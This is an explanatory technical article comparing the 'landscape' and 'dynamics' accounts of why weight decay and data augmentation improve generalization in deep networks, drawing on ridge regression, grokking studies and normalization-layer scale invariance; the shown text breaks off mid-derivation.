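# Why weight decay and data augmentation help deep networks: the competing explanations and the experiments that test them

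## Weight decay, data augmentation and the puzzle they pose

Weight decay and data augmentation are standard ways to make a neural network more accurate on inputs outside its training data. Weight decay shrinks all of the network's weights by a tiny fraction at every training step. Data augmentation replaces the training examples with randomly altered copies, such as shifted or mirrored photographs. Both are regularizers, meaning methods that keep a model from fitting noise. Hanson and Pratt described weight decay in 1988, and Baird was generating randomly degraded images for training by 1992. Most recipes for training image classifiers still include both. Researchers agree that they usually help but disagree about why. The disagreement starts from the fact that large networks can fit their training data perfectly with or without them.

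### Training a network

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which we can write as a vector w. An image classifier takes an image and outputs a probability for each class. We usually measure its error with the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the correct class. The loss is 0 when that probability is 1, about 0.7 when it is 0.5, and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. The training loss L(w) is the average of this loss over all training examples.

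Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) lowers this loss in small steps. At each step the algorithm picks a random handful of examples, the mini-batch, computes the gradient g of their loss with respect to the weights, and moves the weights a little way downhill:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η gₜ

Here η is the learning rate. The mini-batch gradient differs randomly from the gradient on the full training set, and this difference is called the gradient noise. An epoch is one pass through the training set.

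Practitioners add two refinements, momentum and a learning-rate schedule. Momentum replaces the latest gradient with a running sum of gradients, typically keeping 90% of the old sum at each step, which smooths the path. A learning-rate schedule lowers η as training proceeds. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), which introduced the ResNet family of image networks, η starts at 0.1 and falls by a factor of 10 each time the error stops improving.

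The aim of training is low error on a separate test set, and the difference between test and training error is called the generalization gap. This gap is hard to reason about in modern networks because they are overparameterized, meaning they have enough weights to fit the training set exactly in many different ways. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) proved in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can assign any labels to n examples of dimension d. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of tiny photographs in ten classes, that is a little over 100,000 weights. The small networks in their CIFAR-10 experiments had between 1.2 and 1.7 million.

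### Weight decay and the L2 penalty

Weight decay multiplies the weights by a factor slightly below one before each gradient step:

wₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηλ) wₜ − η gₜ

The coefficient λ sets the strength of weight decay. In *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 with a starting learning rate η of 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, so each step of plain SGD would multiply the weights by 1 − ηλ = 0.99995 before adding the gradient update. At their batch size of 128, an epoch has 391 steps, so every weight would shrink by about 2% per epoch unless the gradient updates offset the decay.

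The L2 penalty starts from the loss instead. It adds half of λ times the sum of the squared weights:

L(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

The gradient of the added term is λw, so an SGD step on the penalized loss gives wₜ − η(gₜ + λwₜ), which rearranges to (1 − ηλ)wₜ − ηgₜ. This is the weight decay update, so an L2 penalty and weight decay are equivalent under plain SGD.

Under other optimizers, the penalty and direct shrinkage have different effects. According to *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025), they already differ with momentum, because the penalty's gradient enters the decaying sum of past gradients and keeps acting for many steps, whereas direct shrinkage acts once. With 90% momentum, each penalty gradient has about ten times as much effect in total, so the difference there is mostly one of strength.

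With Adam, the most common optimizer for language models, it is more serious. Adam tracks a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average v of its square, then moves the weight by η m/(√v + ε), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v evens out the steps between weights with large gradients and weights with small ones. If the L2 penalty is part of the loss, its gradient λw goes through the same division. Take two weights of equal size, one with a typical gradient of 0.1 and the other of 0.001. The penalty will pull on the second roughly a hundred times as hard, for no reason to do with regularization. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, proved that no choice of L2 coefficient reproduces uniform shrinkage under an optimizer that rescales weights unequally. Their remedy, AdamW, takes the shrinkage out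 of the rescaling:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η m/(√v + ε) − ηλ wₜ

On CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet, decoupled weight decay gave Adam a test error about 15% lower, in relative terms, than the L2 penalty did. Software libraries had often called the L2 penalty "weight decay", so older results for "Adam with weight decay" may actually be for Adam with an L2 penalty.

Values of λ do not transfer between optimizers either. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists 0.1 as typical for language models, a thousand times the 0.0001 in the original ResNet recipe. But each step shrinks the weights by a fraction ηλ, and Adam-type optimizers use a much smaller learning rate η.

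### Data augmentation

If ℓ(x) is the loss on a training image x, data augmentation replaces it with the average of ℓ(g(x)) over random transformations g, usually with the label unchanged. For example, if the only transformation is a left-right flip that happens half the time, the new loss is ½ℓ(x) + ½ℓ(mirrored x). The ResNet recipe resizes each image at random, cuts out a random square of 224 × 224 pixels and flips it half the time. In a 256 × 256 image, that square can be in 33 × 33 positions, which gives 2,178 versions with flips.

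In practice, the training program draws one of these transformations per image at each step and uses the gradient on that copy, rather than averaging over all of them. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, showed that this gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the averaged loss, so SGD on random copies is SGD on the averaged objective. The single draw also adds randomness to each step. In their illustration, a ResNet trained 15 times on CIFAR-10 did better with flips and crops than without, and the gain was larger when it was trained on half of the training set.

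The method depends on the label surviving the transformation. A mirrored cat is still a cat, but a mirrored "b" is a "d".

Augmentation and weight decay therefore have a double character. Each defines a new objective, and each changes every step that the optimizer takes.

### Why the textbook explanation falls short

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) sets out the classical view, in which a model class that is too simple misses real patterns and one that is too rich fits the noise in its training sample. As the class grows richer, test error should fall and then rise. On this view, a regularizer helps by accepting somewhat more training error in exchange for a less complex model. But in large networks, test error often falls a second time beyond the size at which the network can just fit its training data, a pattern known as double descent.

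Zhang and colleagues challenged the classical view by training standard networks on images whose labels had been replaced with random ones, so the networks could fit them only by memorizing. The networks reached between 99.3% and 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million images in a thousand classes, Inception v3 memorized 95.2% of the random labels. Test accuracy was at chance.

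With weight decay turned on, Inception and the plain fully connected networks still fitted the random labels on CIFAR-10 perfectly, but a small version of AlexNet, an older convolutional network, failed to converge. On ImageNet, training accuracy on random labels fell to 87.8%, so the network still memorized most of them. Weight decay at ordinary strength can therefore prevent memorization in some networks, but most of these networks could still memorize with it on. That makes it hard to see how weight decay could help by limiting what a network is able to fit.

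With the true labels restored, Zhang and colleagues switched the regularizers on and off and measured test accuracy, in percent:

| Network and dataset | Neither | Weight decay only | Augmentation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception, CIFAR-10 | 85.75 | 86.03 | 89.31 | 89.05 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 76.07 | 77.36 | 79.66 | 81.22 |
| Inception without batch normalization, CIFAR-10 | 82.00 | 83.00 | – | – |
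| Fully connected, three hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | 52.39 | 53.35 | – | – |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | 50.51 | 50.39 | – | – |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | 59.80 | 67.18 | 72.95 | 77.84 (with dropout) |

Batch normalization rescales the signals inside a network during training, and dropout switches off random units. On CIFAR-10, weight decay changed test accuracy by between −0.3 and +1.6 points, and random cropping added 3 to 4. In the ImageNet row, weight decay alone added more than 7 points, but later papers have sometimes applied the small CIFAR-10 figure to ImageNet. For example, *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023) puts the gain there at 1–2%.

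The ImageNet runs are also a less clean case of the puzzle, because weight decay lowered training accuracy there from 99.5% to 90.6% and may have traded some training fit for better generalization. The puzzle is sharper on CIFAR-10, where training accuracy was at least 99.8% in every run with true labels, regularized or not, yet test accuracy still varied. Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularization is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for good generalization, since the networks generalized fairly well without it and could still memorize random labels with it.

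A defender of the classical view can reply that weight decay still worsens the fit to the training data, if fit is measured by training *loss* rather than training *error*. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its outputs makes it more confident and pushes the cross-entropy closer to zero. No finite weights bring the loss to exactly zero, so without weight decay the weights grow indefinitely. Weight decay stops this growth and keeps the loss slightly above zero. But the network gives up only confidence on examples it already classifies correctly, which doesn't by itself explain why it would classify new images more accurately.

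Perfect training accuracy is also weak evidence of which solution a network has reached. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 copies of a convolutional network from different random starting weights on the same random labels. The copies made nearly identical predictions on the training images. As training went on, they grew more confident on unseen images but disagreed more with one another. Copies trained on true labels disagreed little.

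Something other than the fit must therefore determine which solution training finds, and it need not be a penalty. Zhang and colleagues gave the example of a linear model with more weights than training examples, where infinitely many weight vectors w fit the data exactly. If SGD starts from w = 0, every update adds a multiple of some training input, so w is always a weighted sum of training inputs. When those inputs are linearly independent, exactly one perfect fit has that form, and it is the one with the smallest norm ‖w‖. SGD's tendency to find this solution, even though the loss doesn't penalize large weights, is called implicit regularization.

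### The landscape account and the dynamics account

Explanations of why weight decay and augmentation help fall into two families. In the landscape account, a regularizer changes the objective so that the minima of the loss generalize better, and training is just the means of reaching one of them. In the dynamics account, the regularizer helps through its effects during training, for instance on the size of the steps, the gradient noise, or the region of weight space that the network enters early on, and the final objective matters less.

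The dynamics account cannot explain the effect of an L2 penalty in a convex problem such as linear regression, because the penalized loss has a single minimum and any sensible training path ends there. Golatkar and colleagues use this to explain why the timing of a regularizer can matter only in a non-convex problem like a deep network, where the path can determine which of many minima training reaches.

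The accounts give different predictions for three interventions.

One test is to remove the regularizer late in training and continue on the unregularized objective. If the landscape account is right, the regularizer's advantage should fade as the weights settle into a minimum of that objective, whereas if the dynamics account is right, it should persist. A persistent advantage is good evidence for the dynamics account only if the weights moved after the removal, because a network whose learning rate is nearly zero will stay where it is on either account.

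Adding the regularizer late reverses the predictions. The final objective is the same as if the regularizer had been there from the start, so the landscape account predicts the full benefit and the dynamics account predicts little or none. The schedule complicates this test as well. Golatkar and colleagues multiplied the learning rate η by 0.97 every epoch, which leaves about 1% of its starting value after 150 epochs. Weight decay shrinks the weights by a fraction ηλ per step, so decay that begins at epoch 150 acts at about a hundredth of the speed it would have had at the start, and a null result might only mean that it had too little time.

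The last test replaces the regularizer with something that has the same effect on the optimization path. Training without weight decay, on a suitably adjusted learning-rate schedule, should work as well if weight decay helps by keeping the effective learning rate high, but not if it helps by changing the objective. For augmentation, one can instead keep the averaged objective and remove the randomness by averaging over many transformed copies at each step.

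Experiments on when regularization matters during training have given mixed results. Golatkar and colleagues found that the early epochs were decisive for image networks. But in the small transformers of *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026), weight decay had no effect when applied only during the first quarter of training, and applying it only during a later window of the same length worked as well as applying it throughout.

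Recent opinion on weight decay has moved towards the dynamics account. D'Angelo and colleagues argue that it is never useful as an explicit regularizer, and Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026) note in *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?* that people now often credit it with stabilizing training. Still, the accounts are compatible. A regularizer might steer the network into a good region early and then, through the objective, determine where in that region it ends up. Removing it late would then lose part of the benefit. The explanation might also differ between weight decay and augmentation, or between a small image dataset seen hundreds of times and a text corpus seen once.

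The line between the objective and the dynamics can also blur. D'Angelo and colleagues conjecture that SGD with weight decay behaves, on average, as if it were minimizing the penalized loss plus a further term that comes from gradient noise. That term would act like part of the objective even though the dynamics produce it. To keep the question testable, "objective" has to mean the loss in the training code, including any penalty and any averaging over transformations, and a term that arises only from training noise has to count as part of the dynamics.

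## Weight decay as a preference for solutions with small weights

According to the landscape account, weight decay raises test accuracy because the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² moves the minimum of the training objective towards smaller weights, and solutions with small weights tend to generalize better. In linear regression, we can calculate exactly how the penalty changes both the minimum and the test error.

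### Ridge regression

Ridge regression is linear regression with an L2 penalty. It finds the weights that minimize

(1/2n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + (λ/2)‖w‖²

over n training examples. The inputs usually vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. The eigenvalues h of their covariance matrix measure this, since each h is the variance of the inputs along one direction. Along that direction, the penalty multiplies the coefficient that ordinary regression would find by

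h / (h + λ)

With λ = 0.01, a direction with h = 1 keeps 99% of its coefficient, while a direction with h = 0.001 keeps only 9%. The penalty therefore shrinks coefficients most in the directions where the data vary least.

Noise also distorts the estimated coefficients most in those directions. With 1,000 examples and label noise of variance 1, the standard error of an unpenalized coefficient is 1/√(nh), which is 0.03 in the strong direction (h = 1) and 1 in the weak direction (h = 0.001). An estimate of 0.8 in the weak direction could easily be pure noise. Before shrinkage, noise adds 0.001 to the expected test error in each direction. Shrinkage removes more than 99% of that in the weak direction and 2% in the strong one. It also biases the coefficient towards zero, but in the weak direction it still lowers the expected test error as long as the true coefficient is smaller than about 1.1.

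Krogh and Hertz applied this reasoning to neural networks in their 1991 paper *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*. They proved that in a linear network, weight decay removes any part of the weight vector that the training data do not determine and, at the right strength, suppresses some of the effect of noisy labels. They then extended the argument to networks with hidden layers.

The L2 penalty also has a Bayesian interpretation. Suppose we believe, before seeing any data, that each weight is drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The most probable weights given n training examples then minimize the average loss plus ‖w‖²/(2ns²), which is an L2 penalty with λ = 1/(ns²). For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and λ = 0.0005, s is 0.2. This interpretation gives λ a meaning, but it doesn't explain why independent Gaussian weights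 of that size would be a sensible assumption for a deep network.

Learning theory gives another argument for small weights that does not depend on a prior. If a linear classifier has ‖w‖ ≤ B and its inputs have length at most R, then with high probability its test error is at most the fraction of training examples that it gets wrong or gets right by a margin of less than γ, plus 2BR/(γ√n), plus a small term that shrinks as the number of training examples n grows. This bound does not depend on the number of weights, so a huge model can generalize if its norm is small relative to its margin. Similar bounds exist for deep networks, usually with the product of the layers' norms in place of B.

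But for real networks, these bounds usually exceed 100% error, so they guarantee nothing. Worse, Nagarajan and Kolter reported in 2019 that the bounds can grow as the training set grows, while the actual test error falls. The bounds support the idea that norm matters, but they cannot explain why weight decay adds a point or two of accuracy to a particular network.

### What happens after the training loss reaches zero

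Ridge regression trades training fit for smaller weights. An overparameterized network can fit the training data perfectly with many different sets of weights, so it hardly has to give up any fit, but the penalty still favors the weights with smaller norms. When the penalty coefficient λ is small, the minimum of the penalized objective lies very close to the perfect fit with the smallest norm.

Training takes a long time to reach the solution with small weights. In ridge regression, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance between a coefficient and its final value by 1 − η(h + λ), where h is the curvature of the data loss in that direction. With learning rate η = 0.1 and weight decay λ = 0.01, this distance shrinks by a factor of e in about 10 steps when h = 1. When h = 0, only weight decay acts on the coefficient, and the same reduction takes about 1/(ηλ) = 1,000 steps. Training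 therefore fits the data quickly, then slowly removes the parts of the weights that the data did not require.

*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) illustrates the slow phase with a model that has three weights and one training example. The inputs are 1, 1 and 1, and the target is their sum, 3, so any weights that add up to 3 fit perfectly. If training starts from (4, 0, 2), the gradient of the loss is the same for all three weights, so gradient descent lowers each by 1, to (3, −1, 1), which fits. Weight decay then changes the weights by −λ(3, −1, 1). This lowers the prediction slightly, and the loss gradient pushes each weight back up by λ. The net movement is −λ(2, −2, 0), directly towards (1, 1, 1), the perfect fit with the smallest norm. These are also the only weights that add any three numbers correctly. The paper argues that larger networks behave the same way, moving in whichever direction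 reduces the norm fastest without disturbing the fit.

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, proved a general result for gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero. When the weight decay coefficient λ is close to zero, the path first follows unpenalized training to a set of critical points of the loss. After a time of order 1/λ, or 1/(ηλ) steps at learning rate η, it drifts along that set and reduces the norm of the weights. The proof assumes that unpenalized training converges. Because the set can be curved, the drift may stop at a local minimum of the norm, so the starting point can still affect the outcome.

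For plain SGD with the settings from Golatkar and colleagues (η = 0.1, λ = 0.0005), 1/(ηλ) is 20,000 steps, or about 51 epochs. A schedule that lowers the learning rate slows the drift further. A typical image classifier may therefore stop well short of the smallest-norm solution, in which case the landscape account describes the direction of training more than the final solution.

### A 2026 analysis of gradient descent with weight decay

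Most proofs of this kind cover simplified models or limits such as λ → 0. *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent* (Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin, 2026) covers a broad class of networks with residual connections (each layer adds its output to its input), trained by full-batch gradient descent on the squared loss with an L2 penalty.

One way to bound the test error is to split the space of inputs into cells, one around each training example, and add three errors. The data error measures how well each training label represents the rest of its cell. The optimization error is the error on the training examples themselves, reweighted by how common each cell is. The prediction variation error measures how much the network's output changes within a cell.

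Weight decay acts on the prediction variation error, which comes from how much the function varies between training examples. If a layer's output scales roughly like a power of its weights, shrinking the weights flattens the function, while the loss gradient keeps its values at the training examples roughly fixed. The bound on this error shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ηλ per step, down to a floor set by three leftover terms. This offers an explanation for delayed generalization, because the variation between examples can still be decaying when the optimization error is already small.

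The assumptions are fairly demanding:

- The layers must be analytic functions, which excludes the common ReLU activation (it outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise).
- One layer must have more parameters than the number of training examples times the output dimension.
- Setting all weights to zero must give a stationary point of the loss.
- A surface of perfect fits must lie between the initial weights and the region around zero, so that weights shrinking towards zero have to cross it.

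Under these conditions and some technical ones, the training loss becomes small, of order η², for a stretch of steps. The theorem does not guarantee that the loss stays small afterward, and generalization improves only if the stretch is long enough.

One of the leftover terms is also proportional to the size of the loss gradient divided by λ, which is on the order of η/λ. For η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005 that ratio is 200, so unless the constants are tiny, the bound guarantees nothing at the settings people use for image classifiers. Wang and colleagues describe their conclusions as qualitative mechanisms rather than predictions for a given task.

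### Low-rank weight matrices

Weight decay also makes weight matrices simpler by lowering their rank, which the norm doesn't measure. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output, so a layer with a low-rank matrix passes on only a few combinations of its inputs, however wide it is.

Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, gave a short argument for why this happens. For a fully connected layer, the gradient from one training example is a matrix of rank 1, so the gradient from a mini-batch of B examples has rank at most B. Each step multiplies the old weights by 1 − ηλ and adds one such gradient. After k steps, the weights are therefore the old weights times (1 − ηλ)ᵏ, which is eventually negligible, plus a sum of k gradients with total rank at most Bk. Once the norm has settled, the matrix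 is within a relative distance ε of one with rank at most about

B log(2/ε) / (ηλ)

The argument needs no assumptions about the data, but with B = 128, η = 0.1, λ = 0.0005 and ε = 0.1, the limit is about 7.7 million, far more than the width of any layer. To get a limit below the layer width, the paper used a network 10,000 units wide, a batch size of 6 and a much larger λ, and even then ε had to be at least 0.3.

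The experiments are more informative than the bound. Galanti and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 500 epochs and found lower ranks with smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger weight decay. Without weight decay, batch size made little difference to the rank. Among networks that all fitted the training set perfectly, those trained with smaller batches had lower ranks and better test accuracy. But smaller batches also bring more gradient noise, so this comparison doesn't show that lower rank caused the gain. Galanti and colleagues judged the effect of low rank on generalization to be marginal.

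In *Towards Better Generalization*, Chen, Yi and Yang (2024) proved the stronger result that, after enough training with SGD and weight decay, a weight matrix in a ReLU network is close to a rank-two matrix. They used this low rank to derive tighter generalization bounds. In their experiments, the low rank did not appear without weight decay.

### Grokking

The strongest evidence for the landscape account comes from small networks trained on arithmetic. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to fill in tables of operations such as division modulo 97. In modular arithmetic, numbers wrap around, so 96 + 3 is 2 modulo 97. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol and has to infer the rule from a portion of the table.

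When trained on half of the division table, the network reached near-perfect accuracy on that half in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half stayed near chance until about 100,000 steps and became almost perfect only after nearly a million. Power and colleagues called this delayed generalization grokking.

They also compared how much of a table the network needed to generalize within 100,000 steps under different training methods. Adding weight decay more than halved the data required relative to most other interventions. Decay towards the initial weights also worked, though less well than decay towards zero. They concluded that a prior favoring near-zero weights explains only part of the benefit.

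#### What the network learns

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network does internally. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the table for addition modulo 113, using AdamW with η = 0.001 and λ = 1. The trained network represents each number as an angle on a circle, so adding two numbers becomes adding two angles. For each possible answer c to a + b, it computes the cosine of the angle for a + b − c, which is largest when c is correct. It does this at five frequencies and adds the results, and only the correct answer peaks at all five. Removing those frequencies from the output made the network worse than guessing, and removing everything else improved it.

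Because they knew the algorithm, they could track how strong it was while test accuracy was still flat. They found three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | Training loss falls; the network does not use the five frequencies |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | The circular algorithm grows and the weight norm falls; training and test loss stay flat |
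| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | The weight norm drops sharply, memorized components disappear and test loss collapses |

The sudden jump in test accuracy therefore comes at the end of a gradual change. The circuit takes about 8,000 epochs to form. Each epoch is one step, and 1/(ηλ) is 1,000 steps here, so weight decay controls the speed, but the circuit still takes about eight of those periods to form. In a similar small task from an explainer by Google's PAIR research group, the training loss rises slightly just before the network generalizes. We'd expect this if training minimizes the penalized objective, giving up a little fit for a larger reduction in the norm.

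#### Why the general solution has smaller weights

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) asked why the general solution should have the smaller norm. They define a circuit's efficiency as the size of the logits (the raw scores for each answer) it produces for a given weight norm. A memorizing circuit must store something for each new training example, so it needs more norm as the dataset grows, while a general algorithm handles new examples without extra norm. Above some critical dataset size, the general algorithm becomes more efficient than memorizing, and weight decay favours it. If the general algorithm is also slower to learn, grokking occurs.

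In networks trained on random labels, which can only be memorized, the weight norm needed to produce a given logit grew with the size of the dataset, as predicted, but it stayed constant in networks that had learned the general algorithm.

They also predicted a new phenomenon, called ungrokking. They trained networks on the whole addition table until test accuracy was 100%, then continued training on a smaller subset. When the subset was below the critical size, test accuracy fell to nearly zero. The drop came at the same dataset size for every strength of weight decay they tried, as their theory predicted. This is good evidence for the landscape account, because the networks had already learned the general solution and lost it when the objective changed. If the path of early training had determined the outcome, the networks should have kept that solution.

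Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient. Of 200 runs in that range, at least 6 ended with middling test accuracy, such as 83%. This result is weaker support for the theory, which allowed it but did not require it.

#### Why it takes so long

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, explained the delay by the size of the weights alone. They minimized the training loss at each fixed weight norm, then plotted the resulting training and test losses against the norm. The training loss is L-shaped, high for very small norms and then flat and close to zero. The test loss is U-shaped, with a minimum at some norm w_c. A network that starts with a norm w₀ above w_c fits the training data quickly, and then weight decay shrinks its weights exponentially. Its norm reaches w_c after about ln(w₀/w_c)/(ηλ) steps.

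They tested this on a small network trained to imitate another network from 100 examples. When its initial weights were twice the usual size, it failed to generalize without weight decay, generalized slowly with λ = 0.03 and quickly with λ = 1. The number of steps it took to generalize was inversely proportional to λ, while the number it took to fit the training data did not depend on λ. With initial weights half the usual size, it generalized quickly with or without weight decay. They could also produce grokking on handwritten digits, but only by cutting the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and enlarging the initial weights. They argue that grokking is rare in practice because standard initial weights are usually small enough for the network to generalize quickly.

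Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, proved that the switch is abrupt. They consider homogeneous networks, where multiplying all weights by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. Training starts from initial weights scaled up by a large factor α, with a small λ:

1. Early on, the weights shrink as αe^(−λt) but hardly change direction. Because the weights are so large, a tiny change in direction is enough to fit the data. The network behaves like a linear model built on its gradients at the starting point.
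2. At a time of about (1/λ) log α, the factor αe^(−λt) has fallen to about 1, and tiny changes no longer suffice. The weights then change direction and move towards a solution with a small norm relative to its margin.

Their theorem assumes smooth activations and infinitely small steps, but it roughly predicts the timing in a real network. They trained a two-layer ReLU network on addition modulo 97 with η = 0.002 and λ = 0.0001, so 1/(ηλ) is 5 million steps. The network had fitted the training data by 1 million steps and generalized by about 10 million.

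Lyu and colleagues also used the same theory to construct a counterexample, a dataset where the early solution generalizes and the late one does not. Test accuracy starts out perfect and then collapses, which they call "misgrokking". Weight decay only selects solutions with small norms, and whether those generalize depends on the task.

### Grokking without weight decay

Some networks grok without weight decay, including the one in the best-known plot from Power and colleagues. Liu and colleagues also saw a delayed drop in test loss without weight decay, on a dataset of molecules. *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition* (2024) reports delayed generalization without weight decay when the initial weights are eight times their usual size.

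Two 2026 papers measured how often this happens. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) trained networks of about 12,000 parameters on addition modulo 10, and *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) used addition modulo 31. The results without weight decay vary widely:

| Study | Task | Outcome without weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Power and colleagues | Division modulo 97, Adam | Near-perfect after about a million steps |
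| Nanda and colleagues | Addition modulo 113 | No grokking |
| Liu and colleagues | Molecules, enlarged initial weights | Test loss drops after about 10,000 steps |
| Lyu and colleagues | Addition modulo 97, gradient descent | Perfect in the end, but with no sudden jump |
| *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* | Addition modulo 10 | About 2 runs in 10 generalize |
| *Grokking Can Be Steered* | Addition modulo 31, Adam | 0 of 5 runs generalize in 15,000 epochs |

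In both 2026 studies, weight decay makes generalization considerably more likely unless the penalty is too large. In the first, 9 runs in 10 generalized at λ = 0.1 and none at λ = 1. In the second, every run from λ = 0.0001 to 0.003 generalized, but at 0.01 the networks could no longer fit the training set. Linear models seem to depend more strictly on the penalty. *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (2023) found that weight decay sets the time to generalize, which scales as 1/λ. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023), a linear classifier trained without a penalty had still not grokked after a million epochs.

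Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete because grokking can happen without weight decay. They suggest that gradient descent has its own, weaker tendency to favour efficient circuits, and that weight decay adds to it. This would explain why grokking gets slower as λ falls but doesn't always vanish at λ = 0. It is also consistent with theoretical results for cross-entropy loss, where gradient descent keeps increasing the margin relative to the norm even without a penalty, but extremely slowly.

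*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) argues instead that weight decay helps mainly by keeping the network's outputs from growing so large that rounding errors stop learning. Under cross-entropy, a network that has fitted its training data keeps scaling up its outputs, and rounding errors eventually wipe out the gradient before the network generalizes. The paper supports this with an optimizer that removes the part of the gradient responsible for the scaling. Networks trained with it generalize without the long delay. The paper also cites earlier reports of grokking without regularization under the squared loss, which doesn't reward ever-larger outputs.

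If so, weight decay affects grokking largely through the dynamics of training. That may well explain why some runs without weight decay get stuck, but it is harder to see how it could explain ungrokking, where a network that has already generalized goes back to memorizing after further training on a smaller dataset.

### Objections

The raw norm of a network's weights is a poor guide to its test error. D'Angelo and colleagues trained networks that ended with the same norm but different test errors. Lyu and colleagues point out that multiplying all the weights of a homogeneous network by a positive constant doesn't change its classifications, so the norm alone can't determine accuracy.

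A defender can reply that what matters is the norm needed to reach a given margin, which Varma and colleagues measure as efficiency. Weight decay affects this quantity, because shrinking a homogeneous network's weights makes it less confident, which raises the cross-entropy. But refined measures have problems too. *Grokking Can Be Steered* measured the part of the weight vector that can change without affecting the outputs on the training data. For networks trained with Adam, this part was smaller with weight decay, as the landscape account predicts. But no single early threshold separated the networks that would generalize from those that wouldn't across different learning rules.

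Another objection is that arithmetic is a special case, because it has an exact rule that takes little norm to represent and the alternative is to memorize a table. Varma and colleagues note that their explanation of the sudden jump needs two well-separated groups of circuits, one that memorizes and one that generalizes. They expect realistic tasks to involve many circuits with a wide range of efficiencies and learning speeds. Weight decay could still favour the more efficient circuits, but the gain would be gradual and hard to tell apart from its other effects. The effect of timing may also differ. On modular arithmetic, *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* found that well-tuned constant weight decay led to grokking about five times faster than decay confined to part of training, unlike on its main task.

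The most serious objection concerns normalization layers, which most modern networks contain. They make the weights before them scale-invariant, meaning that these weights can shrink without changing the network's function. For these weights, the penalty therefore does not favour one function over another, and the penalized loss has no minimum because smaller weights always lower it. Much of the evidence above avoids this problem. Nanda and colleagues left out the usual normalization layers, and the theorem of Lyu and colleagues covers only networks whose outputs grow with their weights. The penalty can still limit how confident a normalized network becomes, because the final layer is often not scale-invariant. But for most of the network's weights, any benefit of weight decay must have another explanation.

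## Weight decay as control of the step size

Although the penalty cannot favour simpler functions in a normalized layer, weight decay helps normalized networks at least as much as others. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, trained two image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with SGD and got these test accuracies, in percent:

| Network | Batch normalization | Augmentation | No weight decay | Weight decay | Gain |
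|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | No | No | 83.20 | 84.87 | 1.67 |
| VGG16 | Yes | No | 86.99 | 88.85 | 1.86 |
| VGG16 | Yes | Yes | 91.71 | 93.39 | 1.68 |
| ResNet32 | No | No | 85.47 | 86.63 | 1.16 |
| ResNet32 | Yes | No | 86.13 | 90.65 | 4.52 |
| ResNet32 | Yes | Yes | 92.95 | 95.14 | 2.19 |

In *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, van Laarhoven (2017) proposed that weight decay keeps a normalized network learning by keeping its weights small. In such a network, the larger the weights are, the less each training step changes the function.

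### How the weight norm sets the step size

Take a layer whose weights w are scale-invariant, so that L(cw) = L(w) for every c > 0. Two facts about its gradient follow:

- **The gradient is perpendicular to w.** The loss is constant along the line from the origin through w, so its slope in that direction is zero.
- **The gradient is proportional to 1/‖w‖.** If we double w, we have to move twice as far to turn it by the same angle. The loss changes by the same amount over twice the distance, so the gradient halves.

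Since each SGD step is at right angles to w, Pythagoras' theorem gives the new length:

‖wₜ₊₁‖² = ‖wₜ‖² + η²‖gₜ‖²

Every step therefore lengthens the weights. Only their direction affects the output, so what matters is the angle through which a step turns them. Let G be the squared gradient norm when ‖w‖ = 1. At any other length, the gradient has norm √G/‖w‖ and the step has length η√G/‖w‖. Dividing by ‖w‖ gives the angle in radians:

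angle ≈ √G · η/‖w‖²

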